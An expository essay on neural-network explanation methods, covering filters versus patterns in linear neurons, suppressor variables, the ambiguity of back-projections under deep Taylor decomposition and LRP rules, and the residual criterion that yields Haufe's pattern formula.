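# Why a neuron's output does not fix its explanation: the non-uniqueness of linear back-projections and the criteria for choosing one

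## Filters, patterns and back-projections in a linear neuron

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the class "cat". Explanation methods start from the output and try to show which part of the input produced it. Researchers mostly apply these methods to networks with millions of weights, where nobody knows the right explanation beforehand, so a crisp but wrong picture is hard to detect. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued for starting with a single linear neuron and artificial data. Whoever builds the data knows the right explanation, and there is little reason to trust a method on a larger network if it gets this case wrong.

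A linear neuron multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Its output is the dot product of the weight vector w and the input vector x, written y = w^T x. This formula also covers a constant offset if the offset is treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Deep networks commonly follow each linear neuron with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together across a data set, and it is zero when neither helps to predict the other linearly.

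### A neuron with two inputs

The example of Kindermans and colleagues has two coordinates and two ingredients. One ingredient is the quantity y that the neuron should recover, a number between −1 and 1. The other is a nuisance e, a random number from a normal distribution that has nothing to do with y. Each input is

x = a_s y + a_d e, with a_s = (1, 0) and a_d = (1, 1),

which works out to x = (y + e, e). The first coordinate mixes y with the nuisance and the second contains the nuisance alone. A linear regression on such data finds w = (1, −1), because (y + e) − e = y. If y = 0.5 and e = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the neuron returns 0.5, and it would return 0.5 for any other value of e as well.

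So the two weights are equally large, although the second coordinate contains no trace of y. The neuron uses that coordinate only to subtract it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but gets weight because it helps cancel noise in other inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a reader of its weights may conclude that age matters for the disease.

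In the example, the weight vector w is the filter, which specifies how to extract y from the input x = s + d. The signal, s = a_s y, varies with y and is (0.5, 0) in the numerical case. The distractor, d = a_d e, does not vary with y and is (2, 2) in the same case. The filter cancels it, since w^T d = 2 − 2 = 0. The pattern, written a, is the direction in input space along which the data vary as y varies. Here, a = a_s = (1, 0).

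Filters and patterns are easy to confuse because they have the same number of entries, but they are used for opposite operations. Multiplying an input x by the filter w gives a number, the output y = w^T x. Back-projection multiplies y by the pattern a to give an estimated signal a y, which has the same number of entries as the input. A signal estimator S(x) is a rule that estimates the signal in x, and a linear one applies the filter and then the pattern, S(x) = a w^T x. The residual is the rest of the input, x − S(x). With a = (1, 0), the estimated signal is (0.5, 0) and the residual is (2, 2), which equals the distractor. With real data, a is itself an estimate, and the residual may still contain some of the signal.

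### What turns the filter

The filter must respond to the signal at the right strength, w^T a_s = 1, and must not respond to the distractor, w^T a_d = 0. With two inputs, these equations fix w completely, so w changes when the distractor changes direction, even if the signal stays the same.

| Distractor direction a_d | Signal | Filter w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (y, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 2) | (y, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
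| (2, 1) | (y, 0) | (1, −2) |
| (1, −1) | (y, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (y, 0) | (1, 0) |

The weight on the second coordinate can be small or large, positive or negative, even though that coordinate never contains any signal. The filter points along the pattern only in the last row, where the distractor is perpendicular to the signal.

Changing the direction of the signal affects the filter much less. If a_d returns to (1, 1) and the signal enters both coordinates, with a_s = (1, 0.5), the filter becomes (2, −2), which has the same direction as the original (1, −1) and twice its length. In Kindermans and colleagues' account, the distractor therefore largely determines the direction of the weight vector, and we cannot tell from the weight vector alone which part of the input produced the output.

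The argument requires a distractor that appears in several inputs at once, so that the neuron can use one input to cancel the distractor in another. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, no choice of weights can subtract it. The shortest filter that satisfies w^T a_s = 1 then points in the signal direction a_s, and it is roughly right to interpret the weights as the signal pattern. How misleading the weights are therefore depends on the data, and two neurons with identical weights can require different explanations.

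### Function, signal and attribution

Part of the confusion comes from the word "explanation", which covers at least three different objects. Kindermans and colleagues separate them as follows.

The function is the operation the neuron performs on its input. For a linear neuron this is w, which is also the gradient, the rate at which y changes as each input changes. In deep networks, the function is usually displayed as a saliency map, a picture of the gradient of one output with respect to every pixel. In the example, w = (1, −1) describes the neuron accurately, because raising the second input by one while holding the first fixed lowers the output by one.

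The signal, a y, is the part of this input that contains y. It shows where in the input one could measure the quantity the neuron detects.

The attribution is the share of y that belongs to each input coordinate. For a linear neuron it is the element-by-element product of w and the signal, w ⊙ a y, and its entries add up to y. In the original example it is (0.5, 0), which happens to equal the signal. In the variant with a_s = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, −2), the weights, signal and attribution all differ. For y = 0.5 the signal is (0.5, 0.25) and the attribution is (1, −0.5), which again sums to 0.5. The second coordinate now contains signal, but its contribution to the output is negative.

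It is reasonable to want any of the three. Mistakes arise when a method computes one and its user interprets it as another. For a long time, the most common mistake was to interpret w as a.

### Brain maps made of weights

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. Brain scanners and electrode caps record many channels at once, and for years analysts related each channel separately to the task the subject was doing. Classifiers that combine channels can cancel noise and detect weaker effects. They spread quickly under the name "decoding", and Norman, Polyn and colleagues credited the approach with impressive feats of mind reading in a review. A linear classifier has one weight per channel, so it was natural to plot the weights on a picture of a brain.

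In a typical case, *Multivariate Analysis of 18F-DMFP PET Data to Assist the Diagnosis of Parkinsonism* trained a linear classifier to tell Parkinson's disease from related disorders. It took the weight of each voxel (a small cube of the scan) as that voxel's importance and averaged the weights over brain regions. As expected, the striatum had the highest average weight, but the olfactory bulb and the thalamus also received high weights. The weights don't show whether these two regions differ between the diseases or helped the classifier correct readings from elsewhere. *Clinical Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches in Schizophrenia* includes a brain map of all weights above 30% of the maximum, but warns against ever drawing conclusions about particular locations from them.

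Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) turned this unease into a clear argument in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, published in NeuroImage in 2014. The contrast between filters and patterns comes from this paper. Its first example has the same structure as the two-input neuron. Channel 1 picks up the brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, channel 2 picks up the heartbeat alone, and the best classifier subtracts one channel from the other. They point out that one can infer from the two non-zero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

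Their second example shows that the useless channel can get the larger weight. Two classes of data differ on average in channel 1 but not in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone correlates with the class label at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier and the best possible one for these data, reaches 0.92 while putting twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1. In a larger simulation with 64 channels, several classifiers put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that contained only the distractor. These weights recurred across repetitions, so a significance test would have confirmed them. More data would not have exposed the error of reading them as evidence of signal in that corner, since the weights were correct for classification.

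How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs an accurate estimate of y and does not have to interpret the weights. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, and could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue if guided by a map of the weights. Haufe and colleagues describe these two situations with two kinds of model. A backward model computes the hidden quantity from the measurements, and its parameters are filters. A forward model describes how the hidden quantity gives rise to the measurements, and its parameters are patterns.

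There is less direct evidence about the size of the problem in real recordings, because the correct answer is rarely known. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Support Vector Machine for Analyzing Contributions of Brain Regions During Task-State fMRI*, compared the 25 regions that a linear classifier used to separate a maths task from a story task with the regions that a conventional analysis found active. Of the 25, the conventional analysis found thirteen active and twelve not. Noise cancellation could produce this mismatch, but so could activity too weak for the conventional region-by-region test to detect.

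### Image networks and the way back to the pixels

Work in computer vision also led to back-projections. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know what the inner units of an image classifier respond to, and proposed to "map these activities back to the input pixel space". Their method, DeConvNet, keeps the activation of one unit, sets all others in its layer to zero, and works down through the network. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so DeConvNet first puts the values back at the positions where those maxima had been. It then applies a ReLU and the layer's transposed filters, and repeats these steps in each layer below until it reaches the pixels.

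This is a back-projection, and its stated aim is to recover the signal. The pictures looked convincing, with dog faces and birds' legs standing out from their backgrounds. Zeiler and Fergus also tested them by sliding a grey square over the image, and the unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that the projection had highlighted. This is good evidence that the unit depends on those pixels, but weaker evidence that they contain the signal, because covering a suppressor variable also changes the output. In the example, replacing the second input with 0 changes the neuron's output from 0.5 to 2.5.

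Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, soon showed that DeConvNet computes the same thing as the gradient except in its treatment of ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed that treatment again and called the result guided backpropagation. A single linear neuron has no ReLU, so all these methods return its filter. The filter shows the neuron's function, even when the method was meant to show the signal.

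Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, working in Berlin, connected the two literatures in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016). They found it striking that methods for explaining networks relied mainly on the gradient when neuroimaging researchers considered the same procedure unsuitable. Sven Dähne co-wrote both this paper and the brain-imaging paper. The two-input example appeared a year later.

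In that example, the transposed filter projects the output 0.5 back to (0.5, −0.5), but the true signal is (0.5, 0). The scale is also wrong, because the neuron outputs 1 when given (0.5, −0.5). Halving the vector to (0.25, −0.25) brings the output back to 0.5, but the true signal and infinitely many other vectors also produce 0.5. We know that a = (1, 0) in the example because Kindermans and colleagues chose it. For a trained neuron, we have w and a set of inputs but not a, so we have to choose an a to project the output back.

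## Why reproducing the output leaves many valid back-projections

An estimated signal should at least produce the same output as the input it came from. If a neuron returns 0.5 for an input, it should also return 0.5 for the signal estimated from that input. This is the output constraint, w^T S(x) = y. The unscaled filter does not satisfy it, but infinitely many other vectors do.

### One equation for D unknowns

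For a linear estimator S(x) = a w^T x, the neuron's response to the estimated signal is w^T S(x) = (w^T a)(w^T x) = (w^T a) y. This equals y for every input exactly when w^T a = 1. With D inputs, the pattern a has D unknown entries but only has to satisfy this one linear equation, so the solutions form a flat surface of dimension D − 1, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A neuron applied to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which leaves 150,527 free dimensions.

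Kindermans and colleagues construct solutions by taking any vector u for which w^T u is not zero and dividing it by that number to get a = u / (w^T u), so that w^T a = 1. Every solution can be produced this way, since a valid a can itself serve as u. The method fails only for directions perpendicular to w, because the output does not change along them. A random vector is almost never perpendicular to w, so nearly any random vector becomes a valid pattern after rescaling.

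The matrix a w^T is a projection, because the constraint w^T a = 1 means that applying it twice gives a (w^T a) w^T = a w^T, the same as applying it once. It moves each input onto the line through a, parallel to the surface of inputs with output zero. This movement is perpendicular to the line only when a = w / (w^T w). Every other valid a gives a slanted projection, and the constraint permits any slant.

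The residual does not distinguish between valid choices of a either, because the neuron's response to it is always w^T (x − S(x)) = y − (w^T a) y = 0. So for every valid a, the neuron returns y for the estimated signal and 0 for the residual. Two candidates a and a' differ by a vector with w^T (a − a') = 0, and adding such a vector to an input never changes the output, so no experiment that only reads this neuron's output can separate them. Kindermans and colleagues instead use the data to choose, scoring each candidate on how well its residual still predicts y.

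### Estimators with even more freedom

We have no strong reason to restrict the estimator to one fixed direction a. A general linear estimator is S(x) = Bx, where B is a D-by-D matrix, and the output constraint becomes w^T B = w^T. This gives D equations for the D² entries of B, so D² − D entries remain free. With two inputs, the rank-one estimators a w^T have one free number and the general ones have two.

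The larger class includes the identity, B = I, which treats the whole input as signal. It also includes compromises such as B = a w^T + c (I − a w^T), which add a fraction c of the residual back to the signal. Since the neuron returns 0 for the residual, the output stays correct for any c. These compromises are generally not projections, because applying B a second time changes the result. With c = 0.5, for example, it halves the residual again.

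The direction may also depend on the input, since any rule a(x) satisfies the constraint if w^T a(x) = 1 for each x. The identity estimator is one such rule, because choosing u = x gives S(x) = x y / (w^T x) = x whenever y is not zero. Under such a rule, two inputs with the same output can have different patterns, and the constraint does not limit how much they differ.

### Four explanations of one output

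In the two-input example, w = (1, −1), so w^T a = 1 requires the first entry of a to exceed the second by one. All valid patterns therefore have the form

a = (1 + t, t), with attribution w ⊙ a y = (1 + t, −t) y,

where t can be any number. The entries of the attribution add up to y for every t. For y = 1 and e = 3, the input is (4, 3), and four of the possible estimators give the following.

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Residual | Attribution |
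|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |
| t = −1/2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| t = 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Identity | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |

In all four rows, the signal gives the output 1, the residual gives 0, and the attribution adds up to 1. But the attributions differ in how much the second input contributes. It contributes nothing for t = 0, which is the only row that matches the true signal. It contributes half of the output for t = −1/2 and a negative amount in the other two rows.

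Another problem with the identity estimator is that its attribution changes with the nuisance e even when the output does not. The estimator corresponds to t = e/y, which is 3 for the input (4, 3). If e rises from 3 to 30, the output is still 1, but the attribution becomes (31, −30). An estimator with a fixed t would return the same attribution for both inputs.

When no weight is zero, any division of the output among the inputs corresponds to some valid pattern. For any D numbers r_i, positive or negative, that add up to 1, setting a_i = r_i / w_i gives w^T a = 1 and assigns each input i the share r_i y. Many attribution methods are designed so that the shares add up to the output, a property called conservation. For a single neuron, conservation is the output constraint in another form, so it cannot help choose between the candidates.

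### A root point is a choice of distractor

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, introduced, starts from a different idea. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the reference point, only the second part remains, and it splits naturally into one term per input. They call such a reference a root point. For a linear neuron the expansion is exact, and with root point x_0 the attribution is

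w ⊙ (x − x_0), with w^T x_0 = 0.

Comparing this with w ⊙ S(x) shows that x − x_0 corresponds to the estimated signal and x_0 to the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues point out that choosing a root point therefore amounts to estimating the distractor. In the two-input example, the root points are all points of the form (c, c), and for a given input each c corresponds to one t. The residual column of the table above lists root points.

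Montavon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a detector for buildings. Its root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The blurred photograph illustrates a distractor well, but making it requires a person to see where the building is. To choose a root without that help, they suggest the nearest one, which removes the object while changing the image as little as possible. For the input (4, 3), the nearest point with equal coordinates is (3.5, 3.5), about 0.71 away, while the true distractor (3, 3) is 1 away. The nearest root therefore changes the second input, even though that input contains no trace of y.

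They call the root point the method's "one free variable" and say that a heatmap (a map of the pixels' shares) should be conservative and give no pixel a negative share. They then give two heatmaps with both properties, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. In the two-input example with y = 1, these are the attributions for t = −1/2 and t = 0.

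Excluding negative shares narrows t to the range from −1 to 0. That range still includes t = −1, which credits the whole output to the coordinate without any signal. The requirement can also rule out the correct attribution, which has a negative second entry in the variant with signal direction (1, 0.5) and filter (2, −2). Montavon and colleagues considered it impossible in practice to list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and left the unlisted properties to the choice of algorithm.

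### What the established rules choose

One way to find a root point is to move in a straight line from the input until the output reaches zero. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) show in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* that, for any search direction v, input i receives the share v_i w_i / (w^T v) of the output. This is the attribution for a = v / (w^T v), so v is the arbitrary vector u from the earlier recipe. The rules in common use differ only in search direction.

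The z-rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that passes the output value back through a network, dividing it among each neuron's inputs in turn. The rule searches along the input and reaches zero, so it is the identity estimator. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. Kindermans and colleagues trace the noise in its heatmaps to the distractor. The attribution is w ⊙ x = w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d, which for the input (4, 3) is (1, 0) + (3, −3). The distractor's contributions, 3 and −3, cancel when the neuron sums the entries in the forward pass, but they remain visible in the heatmap because it shows each entry separately.

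The w²-rule finds the nearest root by searching along the filter w. Its pattern is w / (w^T w), so each input's share is proportional to its squared weight. DeConvNet and guided backpropagation also use the filter's direction. The result is correct only when the filter points in the same direction as the signal's pattern. In the two-input example, the w²-rule assigns half of the output to the suppressor variable.

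The z+ rule is meant for neurons whose inputs are ReLU outputs and so are never negative. The nearest root may have negative coordinates, which such inputs cannot have. The rule avoids this by lowering only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, until the output reaches zero. For (4, 3), it lowers the first input to 3, which gives the true distractor, (3, 3).

This success depends on the signal being confined to the one input with a positive weight. Consider a neuron with three non-negative inputs, (y + e, f, e + f), with nuisances e and f. The filter (1, 1, −1) recovers y, and only the first input contains signal. With y = 2, e = 1 and f = 1, the input is (3, 1, 2) and the z+ rule returns (1.5, 0.5, 0). If f rises to 6, the input becomes (3, 6, 7), the output is still 2, and the rule returns about (0.67, 1.33, 0). Most of the credit now goes to the second input,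 which contains only nuisance.

For pixels, which have a lowest and a highest possible value, Montavon and colleagues derived the z^B-rule. It searches towards a corner of the permitted range, lowering inputs with positive weights towards the minimum and raising those with negative weights towards the maximum. A later rule, the γ-rule, searches along the input after multiplying the coordinates with positive weights by 1 + γ. As Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note, it approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. With γ = 0 it is the identity estimator. For the input (4, 3), the rules give these results:

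| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |
| γ, with γ = 1 | (8, 3) | (2.4, 2.4) | (1.6, −0.6) |
| w² | (1, −1) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| z^B, range −5 to 5 | (9, −2) | (3.18, 3.18) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| z^B, range −10 to 10 | (14, −7) | (3.33, 3.33) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| z+ | (4, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |

The two z^B rows have the same neuron, input and output, and differ only in the range the user declares for the inputs.

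Montavon and colleagues compared several rules on images of paired handwritten digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Each digit from 0 to 3 appeared next to a digit from 4 to 9. The w²-rule and the z^B-rule both assigned most of the output to the digit from 0 to 3, and both rules' shares added up to the output, but the w² heatmaps were less well aligned with the digit. This is reasonable evidence that the rules can locate an object, but weak evidence about suppressor variables, because the irrelevant digit was beside the relevant one and not mixed into its pixels.

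### Why the Taylor expansion does not narrow the choice

In a network with several layers, deep Taylor decomposition repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. It first divides the output's value among the neurons in the layer below, and each neuron's share is called its relevance. It then treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the next layer down, finds a root point for that function and divides the relevance again. Montavon and colleagues preferred many small expansions to a single expansion of the whole network because the whole network's nearest root is slow to compute and sometimes impossible to find.

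Other researchers later cited this mathematical foundation as a reason to trust LRP. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, had found that most methods in this family produce explanations that don't depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Sixt and Landgraf returned to the theory to see whether it explained this behaviour.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient stays the same as long as the input changes without switching any ReLU on or off, and the inputs reachable this way form a linear region. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Otherwise, the gradient at the root point may be very different from the gradient at the input, and the error is unbounded.

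Their first proposition is that splitting the expansion into layers does not relax this condition. At the last layer, the relevance is the network's output, so its root must lie in the output's linear region. The root at each lower layer must satisfy the region constraints of all the layers above it, and induction from the top layer down extends this restriction to the pixels.

The next two propositions concern what happens to the relevance on its way down. Leaving out the sums over neurons, the relevance of a hidden neuron k is

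R_k(h) = g_k (h_k − r_k(h)),

where h is the vector of activations in its layer, g is the gradient of the relevance above, and r(h) is the root point. To pass R_k down another layer, one needs its derivative with respect to h. The product rule gives one term with the derivative of g_k and one with the derivative of h_k − r_k(h). Inside a linear region g_k is constant, so the first of these terms vanishes. The result therefore depends on how the root point moves when h changes.

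Suppose that it does not move, so that r is constant for small changes of the input. Then the derivative of h_k − r_k is that of h_k alone, and the factors from successive layers multiply to give the ordinary gradient of the network, by the chain rule. Sixt and Landgraf obtain

R(x) = R(x_0) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x_0).

With the root at zero and R(0) = 0, this is gradient times input, which is the z-rule again. Constant roots are a plausible choice, since searching for one root in each linear region and reusing it would be efficient. But the method's developers wanted something more stable than the gradient, and a constant root would give them the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root.

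If the root point moves with the input, its derivative enters the formula. The theory restricts where a root may lie but not how it moves, so one can change the relevance in the layers below at will by designing that movement. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

For example, suppose the first layer of a small network copies three positive inputs, and the second layer computes y = h_1 − h_2, with weight zero on h_3. For the input (4, 3, 5), the output is 1. A root point, where the output is zero, must have equal first and second coordinates. One such point is (h_3 − 2, h_3 − 2, h_3), which is (3, 3, 5) for this input. The first hidden neuron then has relevance 1 and the others have 0, which looks correct.

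However, the relevance of the first hidden neuron is now the function h_1 − h_3 + 2, which depends on the third input. To divide this relevance among the inputs, we need a root of this function, such as (4, 3, 6). This root differs from the actual input only in the third coordinate, so the expansion assigns the full relevance of 1 to the third input, which has no effect on the output. If we had kept the root fixed at (3, 3, 5), the relevance function would have been h_1 − 3, and the third input would have received no relevance.

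Nobody would choose such a root in practice, but the proof shows that the Taylor expansion does not justify the established rules, since it would equally support a rule that credits irrelevant inputs. Any merit of the z+ rule has to come from the reasons for searching in its particular direction. The proof does not show that the established rules are as bad as the one that credits irrelevant inputs.

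The reasons for choosing one rule over another are fairly weak. Montavon and colleagues originally selected rules by the range of permitted inputs, but many root points lie within any given range. Sixt and Landgraf quote later advice from the method's developers to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". They contrast this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, which four axioms determine uniquely. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms.

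They also considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, so that root points would no longer have to stay inside a small linear region. But each layer would then add an order of derivatives, so a network with n layers would require derivatives of order n, and it is unclear how such long chains behave.

### Root points in the wrong region

Users rarely search for root points in a deep network. Instead, they apply the rules for a single neuron at every layer, assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that no such constant can hold for all inputs. It can hold locally if the root point stays in the input's linear region, but the rules don't ensure that it does.

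Montavon and colleagues required the biases, the constant offsets of the neurons, to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root, but this restriction does not solve the problem. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample in which every bias is −1. The output at the origin is zero, but so is the gradient, because all the ReLUs are off. The origin therefore lies in a different linear region from any input that activates the network.

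To measure how often the condition fails, they explicitly computed the root points in a network with ten inputs, three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root point. Two points in the same linear region have equal gradients, so the theory requires the gradients to match for all 1,000 inputs.

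None of the tested rules reliably found root points in the same region as the input. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the gradient at the root point matched the gradient at the input for 38.70% of the root points. The share in the same region may be even lower, since two separate regions can have the same gradient. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was exactly the same at the root point as at the input. These root points can't explain the output, because a reference point is supposed to lack whatever produced it.

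The network was tiny and untrained, so we should not expect the same percentages in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf wanted a counterexample, and one network is enough for that. They expect larger networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. If a root lies in the wrong region, Taylor's theorem cannot justify the resulting heatmap, though the heatmap may still be useful.

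### One fixed model and many possible models

This freedom differs from a more widely studied one, in which many different models fit the same data equally well but their explanations can disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies that problem for correlated inputs and proves that no ranking of them by importance can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ranking every pair).

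The proof starts with two models of the same data that rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the inputs first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. The ranking therefore contradicts one of the models, so it is not faithful. Their example is a credit model with two correlated inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining it from different random seeds can make each input the most important about half of the time. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed unstable rankings of this kind.

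In that setting, each input has a definite importance score in any given model, and the uncertainty is about which model training will produce. With a linear neuron's back-projection, the model is fixed and we know w, x and y exactly, but a line or surface of patterns is still valid.

Two small data sets show the difference between an ambiguous filter and an ambiguous pattern. With inputs (y + e, e), only the filter (1, −1) recovers y exactly. Every successful training run therefore produces the same filter, but every pattern (1 + t, t) still reproduces the output. Now suppose that x = (y, y). Any filter (1 − k, k) recovers y exactly. With k = 0.3 the first input has the larger weight, and with k = 0.7 the second does. The filter is now ambiguous, but the data vary only along (1, 1), and this pattern satisfies the output constraint for every k.

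Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their importance scores, which makes interchangeable inputs tie. This would not help with the inputs (y + e, e), because it would average 25 copies of the same filter and still leave t undetermined.

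## The residual criterion and the back-projection it selects

One way to choose between the valid patterns is to test them on the data. If an estimator misses part of the signal, that part stays in the residual, which then varies with y across the data set. Kindermans and colleagues therefore give a signal estimator a good score if y cannot be linearly predicted from its residual.

### Scoring the residual

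The score of an estimator S is

rho(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w^T x, v^T (x − S(x))).

Here w^T x is the output y, and x − S(x) is the residual. The vector v has one weight per input, so v^T (x − S(x)) is a linear prediction of y from the residual. The correlation, corr, is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. The maximum runs over all v, so the score depends on the best linear prediction. This maximum is never negative, because reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of the correlation. So rho lies between 0, where the residual predicts y perfectly, and 1, where it is useless for predicting y linearly.

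An ordinary least-squares regression of y on the residual finds the v with the highest correlation. Multiplying v by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so we can choose the scale that gives the smallest squared error. The v with the highest correlation is then the one that predicts y with the smallest squared error. The square of that correlation is the share of y's variance that the regression explains.

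It may seem odd that the residual could predict y at all, since the neuron always returns 0 for it. But this only means that one particular set of weights, w, extracts nothing from the residual. Another set may extract a lot. In the two-input example, where x = (y + e, e) and the valid patterns are (1 + t, t), the residual is

x − a y = (e − t y, e − t y).

Each entry of the residual contains −t y, but the neuron subtracts the second entry from the first and gets 0. With t = 1, the weights v = (−1, 0) turn the residual into y − e, a noisy copy of y.

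Now let y and e be independent, each with variance 1. The covariance of y with t y − e is t, and the standard deviation of t y − e is √(1 + t²). We can reverse the sign of v when t is negative, so the best correlation is |t|/√(1 + t²), and

rho = 1 − |t| / √(1 + t²).

| t | Pattern | Attribution for y = 1 | Share of y's variance predictable from the residual | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% | 1 |
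| −1/2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 20% | 0.55 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 50% | 0.29 |
| −1 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 50% | 0.29 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 90% | 0.05 |

Only the true pattern scores 1. The filter direction (t = −1/2) scores 0.55. The pattern with t = −1, which the ban on negative shares did not exclude, scores 0.29.

The value of rho also depends on how strong the nuisance is. If e has standard deviation σ and y still has variance 1, the highest correlation is |t|/√(σ² + t²). For t = 1, rho is 0.90 when σ = 10 and below 0.01 when σ = 0.1. A strong nuisance makes the leftover signal hard for the regression to recover, so a wrong pattern can score almost as well as the right one. The best choice is t = 0 in both cases. We can therefore use rho to rank estimators on the same data, as Kindermans and colleagues did inside the image classifier VGG-16, but a score of 0.9 does not mean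 the same thing on every data set.

### Deriving the pattern

To get rho = 1, every prediction v^T (x − S(x)) must have zero covariance with y. Taking v to be 1 for one coordinate and 0 for the rest shows that each coordinate of the residual must have zero covariance with y. The reverse also holds, since a weighted sum of quantities that have zero covariance with y has zero covariance with y too. The condition is therefore

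cov[x − S(x), y] = 0, or equivalently cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y].

Researchers use the same condition when they try to remove a concept from a network's internal vectors. They want to make the concept unrecoverable, meaning that no predictor of a given type does better than always guessing the same value. *MidSteer* (2026) restates a theorem from *LEACE* (2023) that, for linear predictors and squared error, a concept is unrecoverable exactly when every component of the vector has zero covariance with it. In the neuron's case, y is the concept and the residual is the vector that should contain no linear information about it.

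For an estimator with one fixed direction, S(x) = a y, the right-hand side is cov[a y, y] = a var(y). Dividing by the variance gives

a = cov[x, y] / var(y).

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance of one input with the output, divided by the output's variance. We can also write this in terms of the filter. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of inputs i and j. Since y = w^T x, we have cov[x, y] = C w and var(y) = w^T C w, so

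a = C w / (w^T C w).

Multiplying by w^T gives w^T a = (w^T C w)/(w^T C w) = 1, so the output constraint follows from the residual criterion. This requires only that y varies, since otherwise the denominator would be zero.

In the two-input example, the first input has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. With w = (1, −1), C w is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0) and w^T C w is 1. The formula therefore gives (1, 0), which is the true pattern, using only the filter and the data.

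The pattern also takes little computation, because we never have to form C. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* interprets models that predict behaviour from the connections between brain regions. Its importance values form a 400-by-400 matrix with 79,800 distinct connections. The full covariance matrix of these connections would have more than six billion entries, but the pattern needs only one covariance per connection, between that connection and the model's prediction.

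The derivation selects one pattern among estimators with a fixed direction. The criterion is less decisive outside this class, and *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) constructs a plainly bad estimator that the criterion does not penalise.

### Haufe's theorem

Haufe and colleagues had already derived this pattern for brain imaging, in a form that covers several outputs at once. Suppose K linear neurons read the same D inputs. Their filters form the columns of a D-by-K matrix W, and their outputs, which Haufe and colleagues call extracted factors, are ŝ = W^T x. We want a forward model of the data,

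x = A ŝ + ε,

where each column of A is the pattern of one factor and ε is noise. All quantities have mean zero. Without a further condition, any A would do, because ε could absorb the difference. Haufe and colleagues assume that the noise is uncorrelated with the extracted factors. Their Theorem 1 states that exactly one forward model then corresponds to the given filters, with

A = C W Σ^-1,

where Σ is the K-by-K covariance matrix of the factors. No factor may be a linear combination of the others, because Σ would then have no inverse.

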